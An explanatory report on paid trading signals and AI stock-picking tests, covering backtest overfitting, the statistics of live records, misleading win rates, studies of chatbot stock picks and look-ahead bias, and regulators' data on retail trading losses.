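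Some researchers have reported that their own strategies failed the test. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, a 2026 case study, tried 901 policies for trading the shares of Pepsi and Coca-Cola against each other, and the best scored 42 percent. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had only 139 days of test data, which put the hurdle at 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year. None of its strategies came near that.

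Reported passes also need checking. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a score of 97.8 percent for a system tested on Chinese shares. The system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 against a hurdle of 0.93, after about 50 configurations. With the paper's own figures, the formula gives about 88 percent, which is a fail.

Retail buyers can rarely use the test, because sellers don't disclose how many strategies they tried. Bailey and colleagues call hiding the number "a similar kind of fraud" to the mailing scheme, though they think most analysts who overfit believe in their results. López de Prado (2018) noted that no law specifically prohibited backtest overfitting. The correction also doesn't correct for look-ahead bias. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gave a strategy access to the next day's returns, and it scored 100 percent.

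### How long a live record must be

A buyer who distrusts backtests can wait for a live record, but that may take years. The usual measure is the t-statistic, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the uncertainty in that average. That uncertainty is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, so the t-statistic is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy without skill gets a t above 2 only about 2 percent of the time, so researchers often treat 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously.

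A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a ratio of 2 it needs one year, with 0.6 about eleven, and with 0.5 sixteen. The signal account in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.34, would need about 35 years.

After four years, the strategy has only an even chance of passing, because bad luck keeps the measured t below 2 half the time. An 80 percent chance takes about eight years. These figures assume the buyer chose the strategy before seeing its results. If she picked the best performer out of 1,000, luck alone would produce a t of 3.26 on average, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 takes more than ten years to reach that.

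Over a single year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a one-in-six chance of doing worse than cash, and a worthless strategy has the same chance of showing a ratio of 1 or better. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) shows 40 simulated accounts that all have a Sharpe ratio of 1 but whose values remain far apart for most of three years. Even very long records may not show which of two reasonable strategies is better. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) found twenty years of data too short to separate some of its portfolios by their Sharpe ratios.

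The thousands of trades that sellers sometimes cite help their case only if they raise the Sharpe ratio. More trades can do this for a high-frequency firm that makes a small, fairly reliable profit thousands of times a day, and such a firm can prove itself in months. But fifty crypto signals sent in the same week may all be bets on the price of Bitcoin, in which case they are closer to one trade than to fifty. The square-root rule is also approximate. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in a Sharpe ratio changes when calm and turbulent periods cluster together, as they do in real markets.

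Making a profit is even weaker evidence that a signal works. In one of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with randomly chosen weights gained 23 percent over nine years, while an American index fund gained 249 percent.

### Why a high win rate can lose money

Many sellers advertise a win rate instead of a Sharpe ratio. Suppose 90 percent of a service's trades win $10 and the other 10 percent lose $120. Over 100 trades, a follower gains $900 and loses $1,200, an average loss of $3 per trade. She would need to win more than 92 percent of the time to make money.

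A seller can produce a high win rate without being able to predict prices. He sets the target close to the entry price and the stop far away. If a price moves at random, it will rise by $10 before it falls by $120 about 92 percent of the time, since $120 is 92 percent of the $130 between the target and the stop. The average profit is zero before costs and negative after them. If the published record includes only closed trades, he can raise the advertised rate to 100 percent by using no stop and never closing a losing trade.

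A new follower may not see the problem for a while. With a 90 percent win rate, she has a 35 percent chance of winning her first ten trades and a 12 percent chance of winning her first twenty. Her Sharpe ratio will look excellent until the first large loss. The deflated Sharpe ratio's adjustment for skew won't correct this, because it uses only recorded returns, which don't yet include a large loss.

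A service with a low win rate can be profitable. One that wins $50 on 30 percent of its trades and loses $15 on the rest makes $4.50 per trade on average. A buyer therefore needs the average win and the average loss as well as the win rate, and the record must include trades that are still open.

### What a subscription costs a small account

A subscription of $99 a month costs $1,188 a year, which is 23.8 percent of a $5,000 account. Before trading costs and taxes, the signals must return almost 24 percent a year for the customer to break even, and about 34 percent to match an index fund that returns 10 percent. The same subscription costs 5.9 percent of a $20,000 account and 1.2 percent of a $100,000 account.

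The fee also makes it expensive to find out whether a service is any good. Suppose the $5,000 account has a volatility of 20 percent a year. To cover the fee and match the return on cash, the signals need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 before the fee. Signals that good would take nearly three years to reach a t-statistic of 2. By then the customer would have paid about $3,400 in fees, or two-thirds of her starting money, for signals that only covered their fee.

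### Would anyone sell a signal that worked?

A common objection to all signal services is that anyone with a working signal would trade on it and keep it secret, because selling it brings in competitors. If many people learn that a share at $50 is about to rise to $55, their purchases push the price up at once, and the last buyers gain nothing. Bailey and López de Prado say that most true discoveries in finance are short-lived, and that some of the most successful quantitative investors accept no outside money.

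Capacity, the amount of money a strategy can absorb before its own orders move the price against it, is a related problem. If 500 followers each buy $1,000 of a crypto token that normally trades $200,000 a day, they are trying to buy two and a half times a normal day's volume, and the price will jump. The published record will show that the signal hit its target within minutes, although it did so only because the followers bought. A seller who bought beforehand can sell to them at the higher price.

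Late execution reduces followers' profits further. The follower who bought twenty minutes late in the earlier example had to win more often to break even. If the seller's average profit per trade is small, the delay and trading costs can leave his customers with no profit.

A person with a working signal may still earn more by selling it than by trading on it if he has little capital. If he has $10,000 and earns 30 percent a year, he makes $3,000. Selling the signal to 300 people at $99 a month brings in $356,400 a year. The subscription income is also steadier, since even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 returns less than cash in about one year out of six.

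A trader with a strategy that works could try to raise money from investors instead of selling signals. Successful funds do this, so people clearly do sell access to working strategies. But a fund manager controls when the orders go out and can refuse new money when the strategy can't absorb more. He also usually needs a licence and a track record of several years, which a talented newcomer doesn't have.

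Defenders of signal services also argue, plausibly, that small traders can work in markets that funds ignore. A strategy that can absorb only $200,000 is of no interest to a billion-dollar fund, even at a return of 50 percent. But 300 followers with $5,000 each bring $1.5 million, which is also too much for the strategy. A small edge might therefore survive in such a market, but the same limit makes it harder to see how the seller could share it. Followers could trade $1.5 million of Apple shares without noticeably moving the price, but in a market that large the seller is competing with the best-equipped firms in the world.

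That a signal is for sale is therefore evidence against it, but weaker evidence than the objection implies. In a group of 100 people with trading signals, one of which works, a signal picked at random has a 1 percent chance of working. If everyone with a worthless signal sells it, and the person with the good one is equally likely to sell or keep it, the chance for a signal on sale is about half a percent. The main reason for doubt is that working signals are rare. Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues tested 68 market forecasters and found an average accuracy of 48 percent. A handful did well, but the group showed no statistically significant skill.

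### What a stronger AI model changes

A stronger model could raise the share of signals that work, perhaps by detecting a relationship in company accounts that other traders have missed. That is a good reason not to dismiss every AI signal in advance. But the advantage lasts only while competitors lack the same ability, and most retail sellers rent their models from companies that will rent them to anyone. A laboratory or fund with a much better private model would have little trouble finding capital, so lack of money would not explain why it sold its signals instead of trading on them.

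AI also makes it far easier to run many trials. Gencay had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 trading strategies and tested them on American shares from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares in equal amounts. After correction for all 102 trials in the log, its score of 86 percent was too low to pass. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7 percent in total, compared with 40.8 percent for holding the shares. A search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also failed to find a strategy that passed. Newer models may do better, but an operator who sees only the winning strategy won't know how many others the AI discarded.

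Gencay then ran a smaller version of the search five times with GPT-4.1. All five runs settled on the same family of strategies, which buy after unusually large price moves. These strategies made money in the later period, but none passed the corrected test. Because the runs produced such similar strategies, customers who ask the same model for one may end up in the same trades, which adds to the herding risk described earlier.

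*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) found that the more inputs a model combines, the less of its backtested Sharpe ratio it retains on new data. Longer backtests reduce this loss, but for language models they can introduce look-ahead bias, because the training data may include information about the test period.

Followers' bots reduce the delay, but they worsen the crowding if they all buy at the same moment. A better model does not reduce the subscription fee or increase the number of shares for sale at the published price. Even a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, and few AI products go unchanged for that long. A seller who switches to a new model every six months never has more than six months of live results from the model that customers are paying for.

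## How AI stock picks perform when tested

A test can show whether a model's stock picks beat a benchmark. It doesn't necessarily show whether a retail user would keep the profit after costs and delay, or whether a product sold as AI uses a model like the one tested. The best results so far come from a Spanish study in which people corrected the models' work. Models without that help have a mixed record, and two lost more than half their money within weeks in a crypto contest.

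### The Spanish regulator's test

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tested how well four chatbots pick stocks. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index, from 0 to 1 on their prospects for the month. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring companies and selling short the five lowest-scoring, and compared it with the return on the index. They used whatever version of each chatbot was available that month, so the results can't be attributed to a single model. Perplexity also doesn't disclose which model answers a given question.

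The researchers asked in three ways. The simple prompt left the method to the chatbot. The structured prompt supplied a formula with fixed weights for twelve measures, such as the price-earnings ratio, revenue growth and recent news. In the supervised version, a person also went through the answers, pointed out mistakes and had the chatbot correct them. (The paper calls this chain-of-thought reasoning, a term that usually means a model working through a problem in steps by itself.)

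| Average monthly return above the index | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| All four | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |

The supervisors had to correct many errors in the chatbots' answers. One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, a different company. Another gave every bank a score of 0.85. Chatbots treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although in the formula it meant a share was cheap. In one case the chatbot reported a weighted score of 0.71 when its own inputs gave 0.56. Sometimes a chatbot admitted a mistake but kept using the wrong number. Such errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026. The explanations read just as fluently when the numbers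 were wrong, so a user without financial training would have had trouble noticing the errors.

The simple prompt is closest to what most retail investors type, and its 0.35 percent a month was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The supervised result is much better, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would last. One is that the test covered only ten months. The supervised portfolios' yearly Sharpe ratio, measured against the index instead of the risk-free rate, was about 2.4, which would be exceptional for a professional fund. A good period is a more likely explanation than a lasting ability of that size, and the researchers urge caution about the exact figures.

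The study also doesn't separate the chatbots' contribution from the formula's. Returns improved most, from 0.35 to 2.24 percent, when the researchers supplied the formula. Anyone could calculate most of the twelve measures in a spreadsheet, and companies with cheap shares, growing profits and rising prices may simply have done well in Spain that year. A portfolio chosen by spreadsheet would have been a useful comparison. Supervision then raised returns further, although the share of correct individual predictions fell from 57.9 to 57.1 percent.

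An investor would also have found the supervised results hard to reproduce. The supervisors used only information from before the month began, but corrections sometimes took more than a day, so an investor who waited for the final scores would have bought later than in the test. The paper also doesn't mention trading costs. If opening and closing a position costs 0.2 percent of its value, replacing all ten positions every month could cost about 0.4 percent of the account each month, because the short sales double the amount traded. That would eliminate the simple prompt's return but leave most of the supervised one.

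In a further test, the chatbots read companies' official filings. This raised the simple prompt's excess return to about 1 percent a month, but the average for the supervised portfolios fell from 3.0 to 2.0 percent, partly because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents in full.

### Three chatbots with one opinion

An investor who asks several chatbots and acts only when they agree can catch errors if the chatbots make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

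Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, examined daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. Only 1.8 percent of Claude's calls were "sell", compared with 8.5 percent of Gemini's and 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's. The paper doesn't name the model versions, but it is one of the few tests to run so late in 2026.

On 189 occasions, all three made a call on the same share on the same day. About 96 or 97 percent of these were unanimous buys, whether the market had recently risen or fallen. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they were always wrong together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

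3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

Asking all three was therefore little better than asking one. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for a majority of three independent advisers who were individually as accurate.

Zhang did not count "hold" as a call, which makes the models look more alike than they were. If Claude's answer was "buy" and DeepSeek's was "hold", the calculation left out the disagreement. The 189 occasions are also a small part of more than 3,000 combinations of share and day. The finding therefore applies only when all three chatbots answered "buy" or "sell". In those cases their answers nearly always matched, so they were right or wrong together.

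A model that tends to say "buy" looks skilled when most shares are rising, so Zhang compared each model's accuracy with how often the shares on the list rose over the next 20 days of records, about one trading month. In calm periods, the shares rose 53.2 percent of the time, while Claude was right 48.1 percent of the time, Gemini 49.7 percent and DeepSeek 55.8 percent. After market falls, the shares rose 61.9 percent of the time, and all three models were right between 62 and 64 percent of the time.

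Unanimous buys did somewhat better, at 61.9 percent of 97 calls in calm periods and 69.0 percent of 58 calls after falls. But the samples are small and many of the calls cover overlapping weeks, so the difference could easily be luck.

The sample ended in a sell-off in which the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 19.7 percent and Nvidia fell 47.1 percent between October 7 and November 20, 2026. In a simulation that spent the same amount on every "buy" and never sold, Claude's calls lost 11.7 percent of the money spent, Gemini's 7.3 percent and DeepSeek's 11.4 percent. Never selling is an extreme rule, but an investor who sold only on Claude's calls would have come close to following it.

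Zhang also built a strategy that bought stocks based on a combination of the three models' calls and sold them on DeepSeek's "sell" calls. Its return, adjusted for market exposure, was equivalent to 51 percent a year. Almost all the profit came from two chip makers, Micron and AMD, and without them the adjusted return was −8 percent. Zhang had developed the rules on the same data used to test them and tried at least eight versions.

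### The risk a chatbot takes by default

Risk-taking can also be mistaken for skill. The returns on the three models' calls moved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as the Nasdaq-100, so a follower would have gained more than the index in a rally and lost more in a fall, even if the models had no predictive ability.

A user who doesn't mention her circumstances may get advice that reflects the model's default level of risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, answer a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to assess clients. Each model answered 100 times as "an individual investor". GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.7, in the moderately aggressive range. Gemini scored 20.0 and Llama 19.7, both moderate. Gemini's answers were consistent, while GPT-4o's varied the most, so two people who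 typed the same words could have received different advice.

All three models' scores changed when the prompt described the investor, averaging about 10 for a risk-averse person and between 34 and 39 for a risk-seeking one. GPT-4o's score fell from 29.9 for an investor in her twenties to 19.9 for one in her fifties. This suggests that investors can take the simple precaution of telling the chatbot their age, savings and tolerance for losses. But the researchers asked the models to play an investor, which differs slightly from advising one, and newer models may have different defaults.

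### How look-ahead bias gets into a language model

Both the Spanish study and Zhang's recorded the models' answers before the price moves. Most published tests use past prices, and with a language model this creates a problem that older trading software didn't have:

1. A laboratory trains a model on text written up to the middle of 2024. The text includes articles from 2022 about how Apple's shares did in 2021.
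2. A researcher sets the test in January 2021 and gives the model only the news and prices available at that date.
3. The model's answer still depends on its training. It may favour Apple because later articles described the rise, even if the reasons it gives mention only news from January 2021.
4. The test records a profit.
5. The researcher then uses the model on next month's prices. No article about them exists yet, so that source of profit is gone.

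*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, with its search function off, correctly described the trend in Apple's share price in 2021. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove that information from it.

This can inflate a test a great deal if the model has retained the direction of Apple's shares, but may inflate it little if the model has retained only headlines. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the American market. They were right 51.5 percent of the time, and about 45 percent of them lost money. The same news can move prices either way. A strong jobs report, for example, can lift shares when investors fear a recession and lower them when investors fear higher interest rates.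 Knowing the prices is far more useful, as the players who replayed Elm Wealth's trading game showed.

Researchers have three main ways to keep a model from relying on remembered results in a test. They can mask the company by replacing "Apple" with "Company A" and removing dates and product names. Masking allows them to use many years of data, but a model may still identify a company from its figures, and masking also removes legitimate knowledge about the business. They can also use only prices from after the model's training data ends. This leaves a short test period that may not work for later models, since a model trained in 2026 may have 2025 results in its training data. The cleanest method is to record the model's picks as it makes them and wait for the results, which takes as long as building any other live record.

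### Old results on longer periods

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, would still perform well over more years and more shares. They built a testing system called FINSABER and ran the agents on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The first new runs of FinMem covered the same six months its creators had used, from October 2022 to April 2023. The creators had reported a 62 percent gain on Tesla, whose shares fell 20 percent in that period. In the new runs, FinMem gained 5 percent on Tesla with GPT-4o and 20 percent with GPT-4o mini, still much better than holding the shares. But on Microsoft, it gained 13 percent with GPT-4o and lost 7 percent with GPT-4o mini, while the shares rose 21 percent.

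The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024. Famous shares such as Tesla and Amazon make backtest results look better, because they became famous by rising in price. FINSABER therefore drew shares at random from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at each date, including those that later failed or left the stock exchange. It also charged a typical broker's commission.

| Random S&P 500 shares, 2004–2024 | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
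|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| ARIMA, a decades-old statistical forecasting method | 6.9% | 0.26 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

GPT-4o's training data probably covers much of this period, so look-ahead bias should have helped the agents. They still did worse than buying and holding, which makes the negative result more convincing. The agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20 percent, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio averaged 0.12, against 0.61 for buying and holding.

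When the researchers chose shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0 percent a year, compared with 9.9 percent for buying and holding. But its Sharpe ratio was much lower, and its returns beyond what market exposure explained were not statistically significant. The study provides little information about newer models, but it shows that good returns over six months on a few well-known shares are weak evidence that any model works.

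The same gap existed long before language models could trade. Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. Algorithms that had been backtested more often tended to fall further short of their backtests, as would be expected if users had been selecting versions that did well by luck.

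### Tests on prices the models had not seen

StockBench uses the second remedy, a test period that begins after the models' training data ends. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade shares in 20 large American companies between March 3 and June 30, 2025. Each day the models received prices, company data and recent news, and decided what to buy or sell. The benchmark was an equal investment in all 20 companies, which returned 0.4 percent.

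The detailed results show that eight of the 13 models beat this benchmark, although the abstract and conclusion give the impression that most failed to. A reasoning version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best, returning 2.5 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet returned 2.2 percent, OpenAI's o3 1.9 percent and GPT-5 0.3 percent. Every model had a smaller drawdown than the benchmark.

These leads are too small to show much. Kimi K2, which ranked first after adjustment for risk, returned an average of 1.9 percent over three runs when choosing from 20 shares, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. It returned 3.2 percent when choosing from ten shares and lost 4.6 percent when choosing from five. In a separate comparison, all the models trailed the benchmark as the market fell in early 2025 and beat it during the recovery.

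StockBench also did not include trading costs. Replacing half the portfolio every week, at a cost of 0.2 percent of the amount replaced, would have reduced a model's return by about 1.6 percentage points over the four months, which is most of the best model's lead.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days using live prices instead of past data. The prices were for 15 American shares and for contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models that people rated highest as chatbots were not the best traders. A seller who advertises the latest top-ranked model is therefore citing a ranking that did not predict trading results in this test.

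Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the start-up Nof1, gave models more freedom. In the first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade crypto for just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, together they finished with about $42,300 of the original $60,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 46 percent and Grok lost 58 percent. The table compares the other four models with related models in StockBench.

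| Developer | StockBench, four months | Alpha Arena crypto season, about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version: +2.5% | Qwen3 Max: +22% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1: +1.1% | DeepSeek: +5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet: +2.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: −42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: +0.3% | GPT-5: −59% |

GPT-5 roughly matched the benchmark in StockBench but lost more than half its money in the crypto trading contest. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts the loss at 63 percent.) The difference probably comes more from the assets and the rules than from the model's ability to predict prices. StockBench only let models buy shares in large companies, while the crypto contest also let them bet on falling prices, and crypto prices swing far more. A trading agent's limits on borrowing and position size may therefore matter more to its owner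 than the choice of model.

A later season used American shares. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, apparently a student project, gives the season's dates as November 20 to December 3, 2025, and lists eight models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.20. Each model entered four competitions with different instructions. One competition called for high leverage, meaning trades larger than the account's own money. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best.

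Two weeks of live trading is far too short to identify a skilled trader, so the wins by Grok and Qwen are very weak evidence of skill. But losing a third of the money that quickly shows that the models took large risks, and ThinkAdvisor reported that they traded too much.

ThinkAdvisor also reported that the models made wildly different decisions from identical instructions. This can be consistent with Zhang's finding, because Zhang recorded whether a model said "buy" or "sell" about a large company, while Alpha Arena's models also had to decide when to trade, how much to risk and when to exit. Models can share an optimistic view of Nvidia and still trade it very differently. An investor who follows several AI services may therefore see a variety of trades that all depend on the same shares going up.

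### From a test to a customer's account

Delay and trading costs matter less for a share held for a month than for one held for a day. In Zhang's data, Claude's calls earned 1.17 percent over 20 days of records beyond what the market's movement explained. Buying at the next recorded price reduced this to 0.99 percent, and a cost of 0.2 percent per trade would leave about 0.8 percent. On a $5,000 account that is $40 a month, much less than a $99 subscription. The $40 is itself doubtful, because the uncertainty range for the 0.99 percent includes zero.

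The cost of frequent trading can wipe out most of the return a model earns in tests. Zhang and Zhang cite a model that learned from daily share returns, then bought the 10 percent of shares with the best forecasts and sold short the 10 percent with the worst. In tests it earned 119 percent a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.5. If every position changed daily at a cost of 0.2 percent, trading would cost about 100 percent of the account per year. The result also depends on investing equal amounts in every share, including those of small companies, whose prices would move against a large order.

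The supervised method in the Spanish study also takes up the supervisor's time. A monthly excess return of 3.04 percent on $5,000 is $152, or about $132 after the trading costs assumed earlier. If checking the scores of 35 companies took ten hours, the investor would earn about $13 an hour, provided the return continued and she knew enough to find the mistakes. The same work would be worth far more to someone managing $5 million. So even if the finding is right, it would help professionals more than the retail investors who are most likely to ask a simple question and accept the answer.

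A model's test results are also weak evidence of how well a product that claims to use it will perform. In the Spanish study, ChatGPT's results ranged from trailing the index to beating it by 3 percent a month, depending on the prompt and the person checking its work. A signal seller who advertises "powered by ChatGPT" discloses neither the prompt nor who checks the output. The seller may also use an older model, use it only to write the messages, or not use one at all. None of these studies tested a paid signal service, so a seller who quotes them is citing results that its own service didn't produce.

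## What trading records show about retail losses

Unlike the tests described so far, which measured models' picks, account records show what happened to customers' money, and they include the customers who lost it and gave up. In several markets, researchers have had the records of all or nearly all traders. None of the datasets described here identifies customers who followed AI signals, but they show how people who trade the same products usually do. A signal service's results mean little without that comparison.

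### Day traders in Taiwan and Brazil

A day trader buys and sells the same asset on the same day. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) analysed every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, about 450,000 people day-traded, and 277,000 of them traded more than NT$600,000 (about $20,000). About 55,000 of those 277,000 (about 20 percent) made money after costs.

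Because some profitable day traders were just lucky, the researchers ranked all day traders by their returns in one year and checked how they did in the next. Only the top 4,000, less than 1 percent of the total, reliably made money after costs in the second year. The top 500 earned 0.38 percent a day that year, and the tens of thousands with a losing record lost 0.29 percent a day.

These results assume a commission of 0.05 percent each way, a discounted rate that brokers gave only to preferred customers, plus Taiwan's 0.3 percent tax on sales. Most traders paid more, so their actual returns were lower. The top 500 would still have earned 0.24 percent a day at the highest legal commission.

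Some traders are therefore skilled, and a past record can help identify them. The researchers could rank everyone in the market and check their results a year later, but a subscriber usually sees only one seller's good year. Most people who had a good year in Taiwan were not among the 4,000 whose success continued.

In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) between 2013 and 2015. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* puts their number at 19,646. BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports that 1,551 of them, or 8 percent, lasted 300 trading sessions.

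Of the 1,551 people who kept trading, 97 percent lost money. Only 1.1 percent, or about 17 people, earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage after costs. The most successful trader made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, those figures give a t-statistic of about 2.1, which the best of 1,551 traders could easily reach by luck.

The 97 percent figure leaves out the 92 percent who stopped earlier, so it is not the failure rate of day traders in general, though it is often quoted as such. Some of those who stopped may have quit while ahead, and others may have run out of money. The figure does contradict the claim that beginners only need to persist.

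In a later study, *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, Chague and Giovannetti (2025) counted all 968,512 people who day-traded futures in Brazil between March 11, 2020 and the end of 2023. Together these traders lost 9.9 billion reais, an average of 10,200 reais each, before commissions, fees and taxes. As a group, they lost money on 96.4 percent of days. Hairdressers lost an average of 5,500 reais and doctors 34,900, and no occupation had an average gain.

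### Options and futures in India

SEBI, the Indian securities regulator, published the largest recent study, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026). It uses client records from 15 brokers, which cover about 90 percent of the individuals who trade share futures and options in India. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a set price until a certain date.

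In the year to March 2026, 7.86 million people in the sample traded these products, and 87.7 percent of them lost money after costs. Before costs, the share was 82.1 percent, so costs turned a small profit into a loss for about one trader in eighteen. Net losses came to 917 billion rupees, an average of about 117,000 rupees per trader, including those who made money. Trading costs of roughly 250 billion rupees made up more than a quarter of the net losses.

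The share of traders who lost money was down from 90.9 percent a year earlier, but the number of traders also fell by 20 percent, mostly because small traders left. Patankar and Rath warn against taking the lower share as proof that people traded better.

Loss rates varied more by product than by experience. About 66 percent of futures traders lost money, compared with 87.7 percent of options traders. About 88 percent of both newcomers and regular traders lost money, but regular traders lost more than twice as much on average because they traded larger amounts. About 59 percent of trading in index options took place on the day the contract expired, when a small move in the index can multiply an option's price or make it worthless.

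A companion SEBI study found that nearly 97 percent of traders mainly bought options, according to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026). The small group who mainly sold them was the only one with a positive median return. Selling options is still risky because a seller's results, like those of the signal service with the 90 percent win rate, may not show the risk of a rare, large loss.

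SEBI reported that about 90 percent of people who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost again in the third. That is close to the loss rate for all traders in this market, so two losing years are weak evidence that someone is worse than other traders.

### Leveraged products in Europe and Australia

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet with a broker on how far a price will move. The customer deposits a fraction of the position's value, called margin, but gains or loses on its full value. European regulators set a minimum margin of 3.33 percent for major currency pairs. At that minimum, a 1 percent price move gains or loses the customer 30 percent of the deposit.

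European brokers must publish the percentage of their retail CFD accounts that lose money. The formula comes from a decision by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2018). Every three months, the broker takes all retail accounts that had a CFD open during the previous 12 months. It adds up each account's gains and losses, including those on positions still open, and subtracts all charges. An account with a negative total counts as having lost money.

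The percentage includes open positions, so losses can't be hidden by leaving trades open, as a signal seller can do to report a perfect win rate. But it gives an account that lost €5 the same weight as one that lost €50,000. It also counts accounts, and one person may have several.

When ESMA introduced the rule, the standard warning for brokers without their own figures said that between 74 and 89 percent of retail accounts lost money. *Retail Loss Rates 2026* (2026), by the commercial comparison site BrokerRank, collected the percentages that 49 brokers published and found an average of 71.1 percent.

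Some national regulators also publish the size of the losses. *Wyniki klientów na rynku Forex*, from Poland's financial regulator, UKNF, covers trading in CFDs and similar contracts by all clients of the firms UKNF supervises. Australia's regulator, ASIC (2026), reviewed 52 CFD providers. BaFin surveyed the German market in turbo certificates, which are leveraged products similar to CFDs.

| Market | Period | Share that lost money | Size of the losses |
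|---|---|---|---|
| CFDs at 49 brokers in the EU and UK | 12 months | 51% to 82%, depending on the broker | Not part of the disclosure |
| CFDs and similar contracts, Poland | 2025 | 72.2% | 10,046 zloty per losing client |
| CFDs, Australia | Year to June 2024 | 68% | More than A$458 million in total, including A$73 million in fees |
| Turbo certificates, Germany | 2019–2023 | 74.2% | €6,358 per losing investor |

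The Polish figures include only closed trades, so they leave out losses on open positions. Polish clients who made money gained 7,190 zloty on average, less than the average loss among those who lost money, and total losses were more than three and a half times total gains. In Germany, the share of traders who lost money rose to 91 percent among frequent traders, according to *BaFin Reports 74% of German Retail Turbo Traders Lost Money, €3.4B Gone* (Sikder, 2025).

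eToro published the lowest figure among the brokers, 51 percent, and Plus500 the highest, 82 percent. Their customers may differ in wealth, how much they borrow and what they trade, so the range doesn't show that customers would do better by switching.

### Polymarket's public ledger

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A public blockchain records every trade, so outsiders can calculate each wallet's profit. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg News, 2026), a widely repeated analysis, covers the two million wallets active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It uses records compiled by the data company Dune.

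More than 100,000 wallets lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much. Almost half of all wallets gained or lost less than $10. The reporters separated probable bots from other users with a method devised by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego. They counted a wallet as a probable bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades overall. The probable bots gained $131 million as a group, and the other users lost the same amount.

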